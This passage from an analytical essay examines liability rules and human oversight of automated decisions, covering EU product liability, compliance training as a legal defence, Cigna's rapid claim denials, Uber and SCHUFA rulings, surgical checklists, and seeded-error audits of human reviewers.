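A provider generally can't avoid liability by blaming a negligent overseer. Under Article 13 of the directive, a provider's liability to the victim is not reduced because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. Only the fault of the victim, or of someone the victim is responsible for, can reduce it. A contract with the hospital can't take away the patient's claim either. According to the preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and makers must expect some users to lose concentration, which is close to a description of automation bias.

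If a defective AI system and a careless radiologist together cause €1 million of damage, the directive lets the patient claim the whole sum from the provider. The Florida jury held Tesla responsible for only a third of the victims' $129 million in compensatory damages. Under the directive, Tesla would have owed the full amount because McGee was a third party, though the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

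The provider still has other ways to limit what it pays. It can argue that the system wasn't defective, since no diagnostic tool finds every bleed and patients can't expect perfection. Its instructions may support that argument, because courts consider them when deciding how much safety people could expect. It can also claim that the radiologist's carelessness was the only cause. After paying the patient, it can try to recover some of the money from the hospital if national law allows. An attendance record from an AI course could be useful evidence in that dispute.

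A hospital that only uses the AI is not normally liable under the directive, though one that develops its own system can be. Patients can still sue the hospital or the radiologist for negligence under national law.

### Who bears the loss

Elish's account explains who gets blamed better than it explains who pays. Vasquez has a criminal conviction, McGee was assigned two-thirds of the fault, and mock jurors judged radiologists harshly for disagreeing with a correct AI. But Uber paid a settlement, Tesla faces $243 million in damages, and EU law now makes the provider of a defective system fully liable to the victim. Victims have good reason to pursue companies, which can usually pay more than an individual.

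There is less evidence that training or disclosure duties shift liability to overseers. Uber's phone ban helped show that Vasquez was careless, but she might have been convicted without it. None of the mock-jury experiments varied whether the doctor had taken an AI course. Researchers could easily test this by telling half the participants that the radiologist had completed 20 hours of training. If those participants blamed the radiologist more and the hospital less for the same missed bleed, that would be direct evidence that training shifts liability.

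All of these cases also involve death or serious injury. The new directive covers physical and medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data, so it would not compensate a jobseeker simply for losing help because of a wrong profile. She could appeal the decision, or perhaps sue the agency under national law, but the sum at stake would rarely justify hiring a lawyer. If the caseworker misses the error and the jobseeker never learns of it, the jobseeker bears the whole loss.

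## Do these duties reward firms for paperwork?

A firm that rarely pays for its overseers' mistakes has little financial reason to prevent them. If a training record reduces its liability further, the firm may do best to buy the cheapest training that produces one. American employers have had this incentive since 1998, when the US Supreme Court decided two cases about sexual harassment.

### Training as a legal defence

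In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, the court made employers liable for harassment by supervisors but gave them a defence if the supervisor has not fired, demoted or similarly punished the victim. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the victim unreasonably failed to use its complaints procedure or avoid the harm in some other way.

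Boca Raton lost its case. The city had a policy against harassment but had never given it to its lifeguards, including Beth Ann Faragher. The rulings did not require training, but an attendance sheet is convenient proof that staff heard about a policy. Most of the workplaces that Dobbin and Kalev studied had harassment training by 2002, although the courses for ordinary employees showed no benefit.

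*When Organizations Rule* (2011), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues, examined how judges treated such measures in about 1,000 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges referred more often to employers' policies and grievance procedures, and more often accepted them as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked.

Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity. When a law is vague, employers and their advisers work out what compliance should look like. Most large employers then adopt the same measures, and judges come to treat them as what the law requires. We can't tell from the court opinions how many of these employers had discriminated, so some judges may have reached the right result for a poor reason.

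The EU's AI literacy duty could develop in the same way, because it doesn't specify a required level of literacy and plenty of companies sell courses. A judge deciding whether a bank prepared its overseers properly may simply compare the bank's course with those at other banks.

American law often treats firms more leniently if they have codes of conduct, training and other internal controls. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec found little evidence that these controls reduce misconduct. She argued that firms can adopt them for show because courts struggle to tell good programmes from bad ones. Society would then get too little deterrence and also pay for programmes that don't work. Such limited evidence is a weak basis for reducing a firm's liability, though it doesn't prove that the programmes fail.

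US prosecutors say they look beyond the paperwork. The September 2024 version of the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* tells them to ask whether a programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. On training, they are to ask how the company measured the effect, whether it tested employees and what it did about those who failed.

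These are good questions, but outsiders can rarely see how much the answers affect the outcome, because most large corporate cases end in a negotiated settlement. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that judges had reduced the penalty because of an effective compliance programme in only 11 of nearly 5,000 cases since 1992. Perhaps judges set a high standard, or perhaps firms with good programmes usually settle before sentencing.

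### When the certificate is the cheaper choice

Suppose an insurer uses AI to assess claims and can choose between two kinds of oversight. Certificate training costs $10,000 a year, and its overseers miss 30 errors. Effective oversight gives them more time, more colleagues and regular feedback. It costs $300,000, and they miss 15. Each missed error does $100,000 of harm to a customer. (All these numbers are invented.)

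Effective oversight costs $290,000 more and prevents $1.5 million of harm, so it is better for society. Whether it is better for the firm depends on how much of that harm the firm would have to pay for.

| Liability rule | Firm's cost with the certificate | Firm's cost with effective oversight | Cheaper for the firm | Harm that customers bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm bears all harm | $3.01 million | $1.8 million | Effective oversight | None |
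| Firm bears 10% either way | $310,000 | $450,000 | Certificate | $2.7 million |
| Firm bears 10% if its overseers prove effective, otherwise all | $3.01 million | $450,000 | Effective oversight | $1.35 million |

Effective oversight costs the firm an extra $290,000 and prevents $1.5 million in harm. The firm saves money by letting the errors through unless it bears at least about 19% of that harm ($290,000 / $1.5 million).

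The firm's share of the losses can easily fall to 10%. Suppose a third of the injured customers claim compensation. With no special defence, the firm would pay a total of $1.01 million with the certificate and $800,000 with effective oversight, so it would choose effective oversight. Now suppose courts accept a training record as a defence, and it defeats 70% of the claims. The firm's share falls to 10%, and the certificate becomes the cheaper option. In this example, the defence doubles the number of missed errors from 15 to 30.

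If instead only measured performance earned the lower share, as in the last row of the table, the firm would save $2.56 million by choosing effective oversight. However, a firm that had to pay for all the harm would choose effective oversight without any reward, and its customers would receive full compensation. The reward is therefore useful only where ordinary liability is too weak to change the firm's choice.

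### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In March 2023, two news organisations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported on how Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, reviews claims. Its software, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the billed test or treatment necessary. If it is, Cigna pays; otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to decide on claims.

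Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to ProPublica, internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors used a review system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing any patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took about ten seconds.

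The quick signatures may have made many of the denials financially worthwhile. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and it went on to do so. Until then it had paid for every such test without review. A company presentation estimated that the change would add 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. But former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor review the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Even at $200 each, such reviews would have cost nearly $3.6 million, more than Cigna expected to save.

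Cigna also risked little by wrongly denying claims. It estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, and an insurer that loses such an appeal mostly pays what it already owed. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor billed $350 for a vitamin D test, did appeal. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a press release of July 2023, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster and said that it used neither AI nor an algorithm. A longer statement by Cigna adds that the process:

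- covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and takes place after the patient has had them
- automatically pays 94% of the claims it handles
- leads to denials that make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims
- lets doctors resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code
- gives medical directors no incentive to deny claims, since the savings go to employers and other clients

Most of this is compatible with the news report. If the 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that PxDx handled, it handled about 5 million in two months and paid the other 4.7 million. A high payment rate doesn't show that anyone examined the denied claims. Some mismatches may be obvious, so the 1.2 seconds can't be used to estimate how many denials were wrong. Whether PxDx counts as AI also matters little here, because the medical directors, like the Polish caseworkers, were supposed to check a simple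 tool's output and had formal power to reject it.

A doctor who did check carefully says Cigna discouraged her. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who found wrong names, body parts and diseases in files that nurses had prepared. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. Cigna tracked the time its doctors spent on cases. Day says her bosses put her on a performance improvement plan and warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. This is one employee's account, but it describes an overseer who knew enough to catch errors and was measured on her speed.

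### The lawsuit against Cigna

In July 2023, six patients sued two Cigna companies in federal court in California, but not the doctors who had signed the denials. In March 2025, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) let a narrower case continue. Judge Dale Drozd removed three of the patients because they lacked standing. He also rejected the claim that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits. Courthouse News reports that he did so because the patients hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the payments.

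Two claims survived, one that Cigna breached its duty to manage the plans in its members' interests and one that it broke California's unfair competition law. The plans said a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In Drozd's view, Cigna could not reasonably read this to cover a process in which software decides and the doctor merely "pushes the button". This ruling is much less deferential than those Edelman studied. But a judge at this stage assumes the allegations are true, so Drozd has not decided what Cigna's doctors did.

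In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. The patients call the doctors' role "superficial rubber-stamping".

Another patient left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two who remain want to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied in this way. Under the timetable in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they had until 29 October 2026 to ask the court for permission, and Cigna has until January 2027 to oppose the request. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

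That permission matters a great deal for Cigna's incentives. Few people would sue over a $350 bill, but 300,000 such bills would come to $105 million. (Not every denial was for that amount, and Cigna says that most patients never had to pay, because doctors in its network should not bill them.)

### Firms that cannot pay

Making a firm liable for all the harm doesn't help if it can't pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that injurers with too little money take too little care, because they can't lose more than they own. Suppose the insurer in the invented example has only $1 million. It would go bankrupt either way, since its costs would be $3.01 million with the certificate and $1.8 million with effective oversight. It therefore has no financial reason to spend the extra $290,000 on oversight. If it thinks customers might not sue, it has a financial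 reason to choose the certificate.

Insurance can help, particularly if the insurer charges careful firms less. But Bauer notes that exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026, which can leave firms to pay claims with only their own money.

Moving liability to the overseer makes this problem worse. A caseworker with $20,000 in savings can't compensate someone for $100,000 of harm. The threat may frighten her into checking more carefully, but she can't hire colleagues or give herself more time for each case. Her employer can do both, but would have less reason to if she had to pay instead.

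### Users who misjudge the AI or themselves

Liability also works poorly on people who don't realise they are taking a risk. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models users who pay less attention as an AI system handles more of the work. Only some of them know they do this. In a simple example, a provider can build a basic system or an advanced one. Each time the system can't handle a task, the user has to step in, which takes her 40 units of effort and may harm someone else.

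| System | How often the user steps in | Expected harm each time | Development cost | Total cost to society | Profit if users pay for harm | Profit if the provider pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 | 11 | −1 |
| Advanced | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 | 7 | 1 |

The advanced system is best for society. But if users pay for the harm, the provider earns more from the basic one, because users who don't expect to cause harm won't pay extra to avoid it. If the provider pays for the harm instead, the advanced system becomes more profitable. (The example assumes that everyone would pay 16 for the basic system. By its own figures, users who know their limits would pay only 14 if they were liable, but even at that price the basic system would earn 9.)

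That result holds only if the provider keeps its price low enough for everyone to buy. Obidzinski and Oytana warn that a liable provider may charge more and sell only to users who know their limits, who make up 75% of users in the example. On the same figures, the provider would earn the most by selling those users the basic system for 26, for a profit of 5.5. Everyone else would work without AI. The total cost to society would be 44.5, compared with 41 when users are liable, so making the provider pay for everything can leave society worse off.

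*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) applies a similar model to AI that only gives advice. If users judge the AI's accuracy correctly, it is best to make them fully liable, because they then check carefully and pay more for accurate systems, which encourages providers to build them. If users overestimate the AI, they check too little, and the provider can profit from their misplaced trust. Moving some liability to the provider can reduce both problems, but doesn't always.

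These models suggest that the right liability rule depends partly on whether training works. If a course stopped users from overestimating AI, there would be a good case for making them liable. But experiments on AI training have had mixed results, so a certificate doesn't show that the course worked. A law that treated the certificate as proof would make many people liable who still trust the AI too much.

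In the models, one person chooses the system, pays for it and checks its output. That fits a doctor who buys her own software better than a caseworker in a benefits office, where the agency buys the system and the caseworker checks its output. Making the caseworker liable would therefore have little effect on which system the agency buys or how much it will pay for accuracy.

### When moving liability reduces harm

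Moving liability can itself prevent harm if it moves to the party that can prevent that harm most cheaply. Suppose a flaw in the insurer's AI causes 15 of its missed errors, and 50 insurers use the same system. If the provider can fix the flaw for $2 million, the fix costs $40,000 per insurer, while catching the same errors through better oversight would cost each insurer $290,000. Making the provider liable for these errors would encourage it to fix the flaw.

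*The Economics of Information Security* (2006), by Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, gives an example from banking, comparing disputes over cash machine withdrawals in the US and Britain. American banks generally had to refund a customer unless they could show that she was mistaken or lying. British banks could more easily insist that their systems were secure and leave the customer with the loss. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, which Anderson and Moore attribute to carelessness about losses that fell on someone else. The two banking systems also differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive. But their explanation makes sense, because a customer can do little about a weakness in a cash machine.

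Buiten (2022) observes that more autonomous AI systems shift control from users to producers. This strengthens the case for making providers liable for errors in the system itself. The deployer still controls the overseer's working conditions, so it is the natural party to pay for errors those conditions cause. An overseer should bear a loss only if she could easily have prevented it, for example by reading a file she had time to read.

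Shifting liability to a party that can prevent harm cheaply reduces harm only if that party knows about the risk and has enough money for the threat of paying to matter. The people harmed must also be able to discover the error and bring a claim.

### When a safe harbour draws investment into safety

A safe harbour is a rule that reduces liability for organisations that take specified steps. The EU's labelling exemption for reviewed AI text works similarly.

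The best argument for safe harbours is that liability can discourage firms from looking for their own mistakes. An insurer that tests its overseers and finds that they miss half of the AI's errors has created evidence against itself. More firms will be willing to run such tests if the law protects those that do so and act on the results. Texas's 2025 AI law takes this approach, protecting companies that discover their own violations in certain ways, including through adversarial testing. A clear standard can also help a small firm that wants to invest in oversight but can't tell what a court would consider sufficient.

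In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined when American industrial sites under the Clean Air Act kept promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them heavily, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties. Sites with poor compliance records were less likely to do so. A safe harbour for AI oversight might therefore work best for firms that were already fairly careful, and would still need inspectors.

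Inspectors would also need something useful to inspect. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, notes that regulators and clients can see whether a firm assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether she could really overrule the AI. He studies a possible solution: a firm that sells human-checked AI work promises to pay its client if the checking fails. The promised payment has to exceed the client's loss because some failures can't be proved. If the client can prove only half of them, the firm must promise twice the loss to make the client whole on average. A firm with poor oversight could not afford many such payments, so the promise would provide evidence about the quality of oversight that a certificate doesn't. But courts may refuse to enforce payments well above the actual loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has yet accepted preserving human oversight as a reason to allow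 them.

A safe harbour must also offer a large enough reward, and it can never be worth more to a firm than the liability it removes. Suppose the insurer in the invented example would pay for only 10% of the harm anyway, because few customers claim. Choosing the certificate would then cost it $310,000 in total. Complete immunity for firms with effective oversight would cut the cost of effective oversight to $300,000, barely enough to change the insurer's choice. If the insurer would pay for only 5% of the harm, choosing the certificate would cost $160,000, and no safe harbour could make effective oversight cheaper than that.

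## What separates a substantive oversight requirement from a ritual one?

A law can reward effective oversight only if someone can distinguish it from merely holding a certificate. One way is to ask whether an organisation could fully comply with a duty even if its overseers never caught an AI error. If it could, the duty is ritual, whereas a substantive duty can be met only if overseers catch and correct errors in practice.

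The Texas course for government staff is a ritual requirement by this test, since an agency complies once every employee has completed it. Article 26 of the AI Act is harder to classify. It requires overseers to be competent, and an overseer who missed every error for a year could hardly be called that. But a regulator would have to know about the misses, and the article doesn't require deployers to measure them.

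A duty can fail this test and still do some good. A legal requirement for de-escalation training would fail it, because a police department could comply by running a useless course. Yet the course in Louisville seems to have reduced the use of force. The test shows what a law guarantees, and a careful organisation may do much better.

### Legal tests of human involvement

A company can try to escape the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions by adding a person to the process, so courts have had to decide how much that person must do.

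In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its software had only flagged suspected fraud, and that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. A lower court had accepted this argument, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, but the appeal court wanted evidence of what the team had done. According to the summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber failed to show that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act". BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that three of the drivers won on this point. The fourth lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account.

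The ruling makes rubber-stamping riskier because the court was not satisfied with written rules alone. Uber's internal rules already told reviewers to consider facts beyond the software's signal. An interview can also improve a decision, because a driver may have a good explanation for a detour that looks like fraud. But Uber could interview every flagged driver, close every account anyway and still show that a person took part.

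In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic deactivations. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that cooperated on the case, cites a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber denies this and plans to appeal (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters). It says it has never automated a permanent deactivation. The two sides disagree about whether anyone reviewed the decisions, so the case may not settle how good a review has to be. A fine this large gives companies a strong reason to add a human reviewer, but a weaker reason to make the review effective.

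The EU's highest court looked at how much an automated score influences the final decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA would not tell her how it weighted her data, and said that the lenders made the decisions. The German court hearing her case worried that nobody would owe her an explanation, because SCHUFA hadn't made the decision and the lender didn't know how the score worked.

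In December 2023 the CJEU (2023) ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. According to the German court, banks refused credit in almost all cases when the score was too low. The ruling did not ban credit scoring outright. CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains that the German court still had to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

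By the same reasoning, the Polish profiling tool probably played a determining role, since caseworkers almost never refused its results. But frequent agreement shows that a score is influential without showing that nobody checks it. A lender could also make its score look less decisive by overriding it at random, which would catch errors only by luck.

California's rules on automated decisions include a test for proper human involvement. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and a business stays outside them if a human reviewer meets three conditions, quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

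Critics told the California Privacy Protection Agency that companies would escape its rules with minimal human involvement, as they said employers had done with New York City's law on hiring algorithms. They asked the agency to add that reviewers need enough time and resources. The agency refused in *FSOR Appendix B*, which contains its replies. It called its definition a "clear performance-based standard" and said that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time to it.

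That reply could help a regulator argue that 1.2 seconds is too short for a review. But the standard contains no measure of how well reviewers perform. A reviewer could meet it by understanding the output, studying the file and having full authority, and still miss every error. The people affected would still lose the notices and the right to opt out that the rules provide. The law firm Littler tells employers that they can take a technology out of the rules by involving a person in this way, although this may be impractical when AI ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs.

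The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, say that adding human oversight does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The law firm Cuatrecasas says the Commission treats human oversight as "a prerequisite for compliance, not an exclusion factor". According to Arthur Cox, providers also can't avoid the category by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, since the draft treats parts that jointly influence a decision as one system.

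This approach removes the main reason to appoint an overseer for show, but it leaves a gap. One of the four exceptions Addleshaw Goddard lists covers systems that look for patterns in past human decisions and aren't meant to replace or influence those decisions "without proper human review". Providers who want to use that exception will have to argue about what "proper" means, much as Uber did.

### How surgical checklists lost their effect

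Even a practice that works can become a ritual once it is compulsory, and surgical checklists may be an example. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and whether they have had antibiotics. The team goes through the items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre.

Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries and compared results before and after. Urbach and colleagues (2014) made the same comparison for 101 hospitals in Ontario. From July 2010, the province had required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist, which in effect made it compulsory.

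| Study | Operations | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | 7,688 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario | about 216,000 | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The results are compatible with a fall of up to about 20% in the odds of dying, so the checklist may have saved some lives. But they rule out anything like the near-halving of deaths in the first study.

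Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the surgical checklist probably failed because teams did not really use it. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but they had an obvious reason to report high figures. When Pickering and colleagues (2013) watched 294 operations at five British hospitals, teams attempted the check before the first cut in 87% of them, but went through all the information in only 55% of those checks. They did the check at the end in just 9% of operations.

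Alternatively, the checklist may never have worked as well as it seemed to. The eight-hospital study had no control group, the staff knew researchers were watching, and other improvements in the same months could have contributed to the results. At the four hospitals in richer countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant. Ontario's hospitals also started with a low death rate, so they had less room to improve.

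A later programme in South Carolina supports Leape's view. Hospitals joined voluntarily and got help introducing the checklist properly. Haynes and colleagues (2017) found that deaths within 30 days fell from 3.38% to 2.84% over three years at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, while they rose slightly at the others. However, hospitals that volunteer for such a programme and finish it may be better at improving in general.

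Both explanations are probably partly right. Ontario can't settle the question because it collected reports that hospitals had used the list, but not how they used it. A law that makes AI overseers tick a box for each review would leave regulators equally unable to tell why errors persist.

### What the overseer's job must include

In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a list of practices for EU institutions that use automated decisions. It covers most of the working conditions that were missing in earlier failures of oversight. The EDPS presents it as a self-assessment rather than a test of compliance. That is sensible, because an institution could truthfully tick "maximum workload quota" with a quota as high as 400 cases a day.

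Authority is the easiest condition to put in writing. The EDPS recommends that the overseer's job description explicitly allow her to override the system, and that she be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if she suspects a wider fault. Written authority would have helped caseworkers in the Polish offices that banned overrides, but it helps less if overriding takes much more effort than agreeing. According to Green, child welfare managers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for some overrides, and researchers should test whether the requirement helps. It may stop careless overrides, and a deployer could even out the effort by asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those where the overseer agreed.

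Time per case limits what an overseer can find. A caseworker with 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, which may be enough to compare a score with a file but not to phone an employer. More time doesn't guarantee better checking. The Estonian pupils who took longer rejected more wrong answers, but also more right ones. Overseers could also easily fake a legal minimum time by leaving a file open. Still, a deployer has no oversight if its overseers don't have time to read the files.

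The overseer also needs information that the AI didn't produce. If the AI has misread a claimant's income and the caseworker sees only the AI's summary, the summary and the score will agree, but both will be wrong. She could find the mistake in the original payslip. An interview gave Uber's reviewers access to facts that the fraud software didn't have. For the most serious decisions, the EDPS recommends that at least two people check each decision independently, and that the organisation record how often they disagree.

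Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer protects an overseer's independence. Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better when they had to make a preliminary decision. But the participants who judged hotel reviews also answered first and still did worse than the AI alone. People can become attached to a first answer and reject good advice. A first judgement also takes nearly as long as doing the job without AI, so a deployer might require it only for a random sample of cases.

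Even then, recording a caseworker's answer before she sees the score has a second use, because auditors need that answer to tell whether the score improves her decisions. If she changed her mind after seeing the score in 30 audited cases, and the change was right in 12 and wrong in 18, the score is making her decisions worse.

Overseers can't improve if they never learn which decisions were wrong, and appeals, the most convenient source of feedback, are misleading. People appeal against refusals, so a caseworker who hears only about successful appeals learns of her wrongful refusals but never of her wrongful approvals. She may conclude that she is too strict when she is too lenient. Most people also don't appeal. A random audit avoids both problems, and the EDPS suggests sampling a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes.

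An organisation could meet all these conditions and its overseers could still catch no errors. To find out whether the conditions work, it has to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have measured for decades how well screeners spot threats. Software called threat image projection occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat. The software then shows her that the item was fake, or that she missed one, and she checks the bag again without the fake image. Her supervisors can see what share of the fake items she finds and which kinds she tends to miss.

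The fake items may also help keep screeners alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Real bombs are far rarer than that, so without the fake ones a screener could work her whole career without seeing a bomb.

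A fake threat is a seeded error, a known error placed among real cases to measure how often overseers catch it. A job centre could take old cases in which it has established the right answer, change the score to a wrong one and slip them into the queue. The computer would have to stop the resulting decisions from taking effect. EDPS recommends similar tests, which it calls "anomaly injections", as long as they don't affect the people whose cases the institution handles or make operators perform worse.

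Seeded errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors overseers miss. The software engineer Harlan Mills proposed this method for computer programs in the 1970s. If overseers catch 24 of 40 seeded errors (60%) and 30 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which they missed about 20.

That estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, and real errors are often harder. The best errors to plant are ones the AI has actually made, but a deployer knows only about those somebody noticed, which tend to be the more obvious ones. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled fake weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those results show that an organisation can test its staff constantly and still have a serious weakness that its routine tests don't cover. They don't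 show that projected images give false results, because the investigators tested body searches as well as X-rays.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

To estimate what share of errors a group of overseers catches, to within 10 percentage points either way, a deployer needs about 96 seeded errors. The standard formula, for 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.1²

where p is the true share caught. The formula gives its largest answer, 96, when p is 50%, so 96 is enough whatever the true share.

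Comparing two groups can require fewer errors if the difference between them is large. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a group that catches 40% of errors and one that catches 70%, each group has to face about 40 errors. The last column of the table shows how many ordinary decisions would contain the same number of errors if the AI were wrong 5% of the time.

| Aim | Seeded errors needed | Ordinary decisions needed |
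|---|---|---|
| Estimate the share caught to within 10 points | 96 | 1,920 |
| Estimate it to within 5 points | about 385 | about 7,700 |
| Tell 40% from 70% | about 40 per group | about 800 per group |
| Tell 40% from 50% | about 390 per group | about 7,800 per group |

Seeding saves auditors work because the deployer already knows the answers. Without it, auditors would have to work out the right answer in all 800 decisions to find the 40 errors. If one case in every 50 contained a seeded error, ten caseworkers who each handle 40 cases a day would see 96 seeded errors between them in 12 working days.

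As in a trial of training, the deployer needs more seeded errors if some caseworkers are much better than others or if the errors closely resemble each other.

The deployer must measure how often overseers reject correct outputs as well as how many seeded errors they catch, because an overseer who rejected everything would catch every error. Measuring these wrongful rejections takes more data. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, its correct outputs outnumber its errors 19 to 1. An overseer who catches 60% of the errors then does net good only if she rejects fewer than about 3.2% of correct outputs (60% / 19), assuming all mistakes are equally bad. To estimate a rejection rate of around 2% to within one percentage point, auditors need about 750 outputs that they know to be correct.

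A law could base a substantive requirement on these two measurements. It might require deployers to show every year that their overseers catch more errors than they introduce, and so leave fewer wrong decisions than the AI would alone. The law would not have to prescribe a course, a form or a number of minutes, because a deployer that neglected these would tend to fail the requirement anyway.

### Testing oversight before adoption

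Green thinks such tests should come before an agency starts using an algorithm. Under his proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, the agency would have to justify its plan in a written report and then get approval from the public or an elected body.

The agency's report must first explain why an algorithm belongs in the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by the police. For the rest, he asks how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can largely make the decision. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the two mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

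The agency must then produce evidence that people can oversee this particular algorithm. Green suggests first running cheap online experiments on members of the public to find where oversight breaks down, then testing the agency's own staff under laboratory conditions. After adopting the tool, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use it, since habits change. In the invented job centre, 20 caseworkers could review 800 old cases in a day, including about 40 errors if the AI was wrong 5% of the time.

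For the approval stage, Green cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires city departments that want surveillance technology to publish a report on it, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's permission.

The strongest reason for this order is that oversight can't make up for a bad system. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a wrong facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Green reports that the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Better detectives might have caught the error, but the decision to use such a system contributed more to the arrest than any detective did. The EDPS similarly says that systems needing frequent human correction should not be used until they are fixed.

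Green's proposal meets the test for a substantive requirement better than any law he surveyed, because an agency couldn't adopt the tool without evidence that its overseers catch errors. But the agency would run the tests itself, and it would usually want the tool to pass. Staff may do better in a laboratory than at work, because they know someone is watching and have no queue of cases. A city council may approve a popular tool on thin evidence. And because human judgement is the default, an agency could spend years making worse decisions by hand while it gathers proof that a good algorithm would help. Green offers the proposal for government, so it would not apply to Cigna or Uber unless lawmakers extended it.

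### Gaming, surveillance and missing answers

Measuring oversight tempts deployers to manipulate the measure, and override rates are especially easy to manipulate. Green notes that guidance from European and British regulators treats agreeing with an algorithm too often as a sign that the decision is really automated. A deployer could respond by setting a quota for overrides. If overseers had to override 5% of 1,000 decisions, of which 50 were wrong, and chose at random to save time, they would override 2 or 3 wrong decisions and 47 or 48 right ones. About 95 people would end up with a wrong decision instead of 50, and the deployer's records would look better than before.

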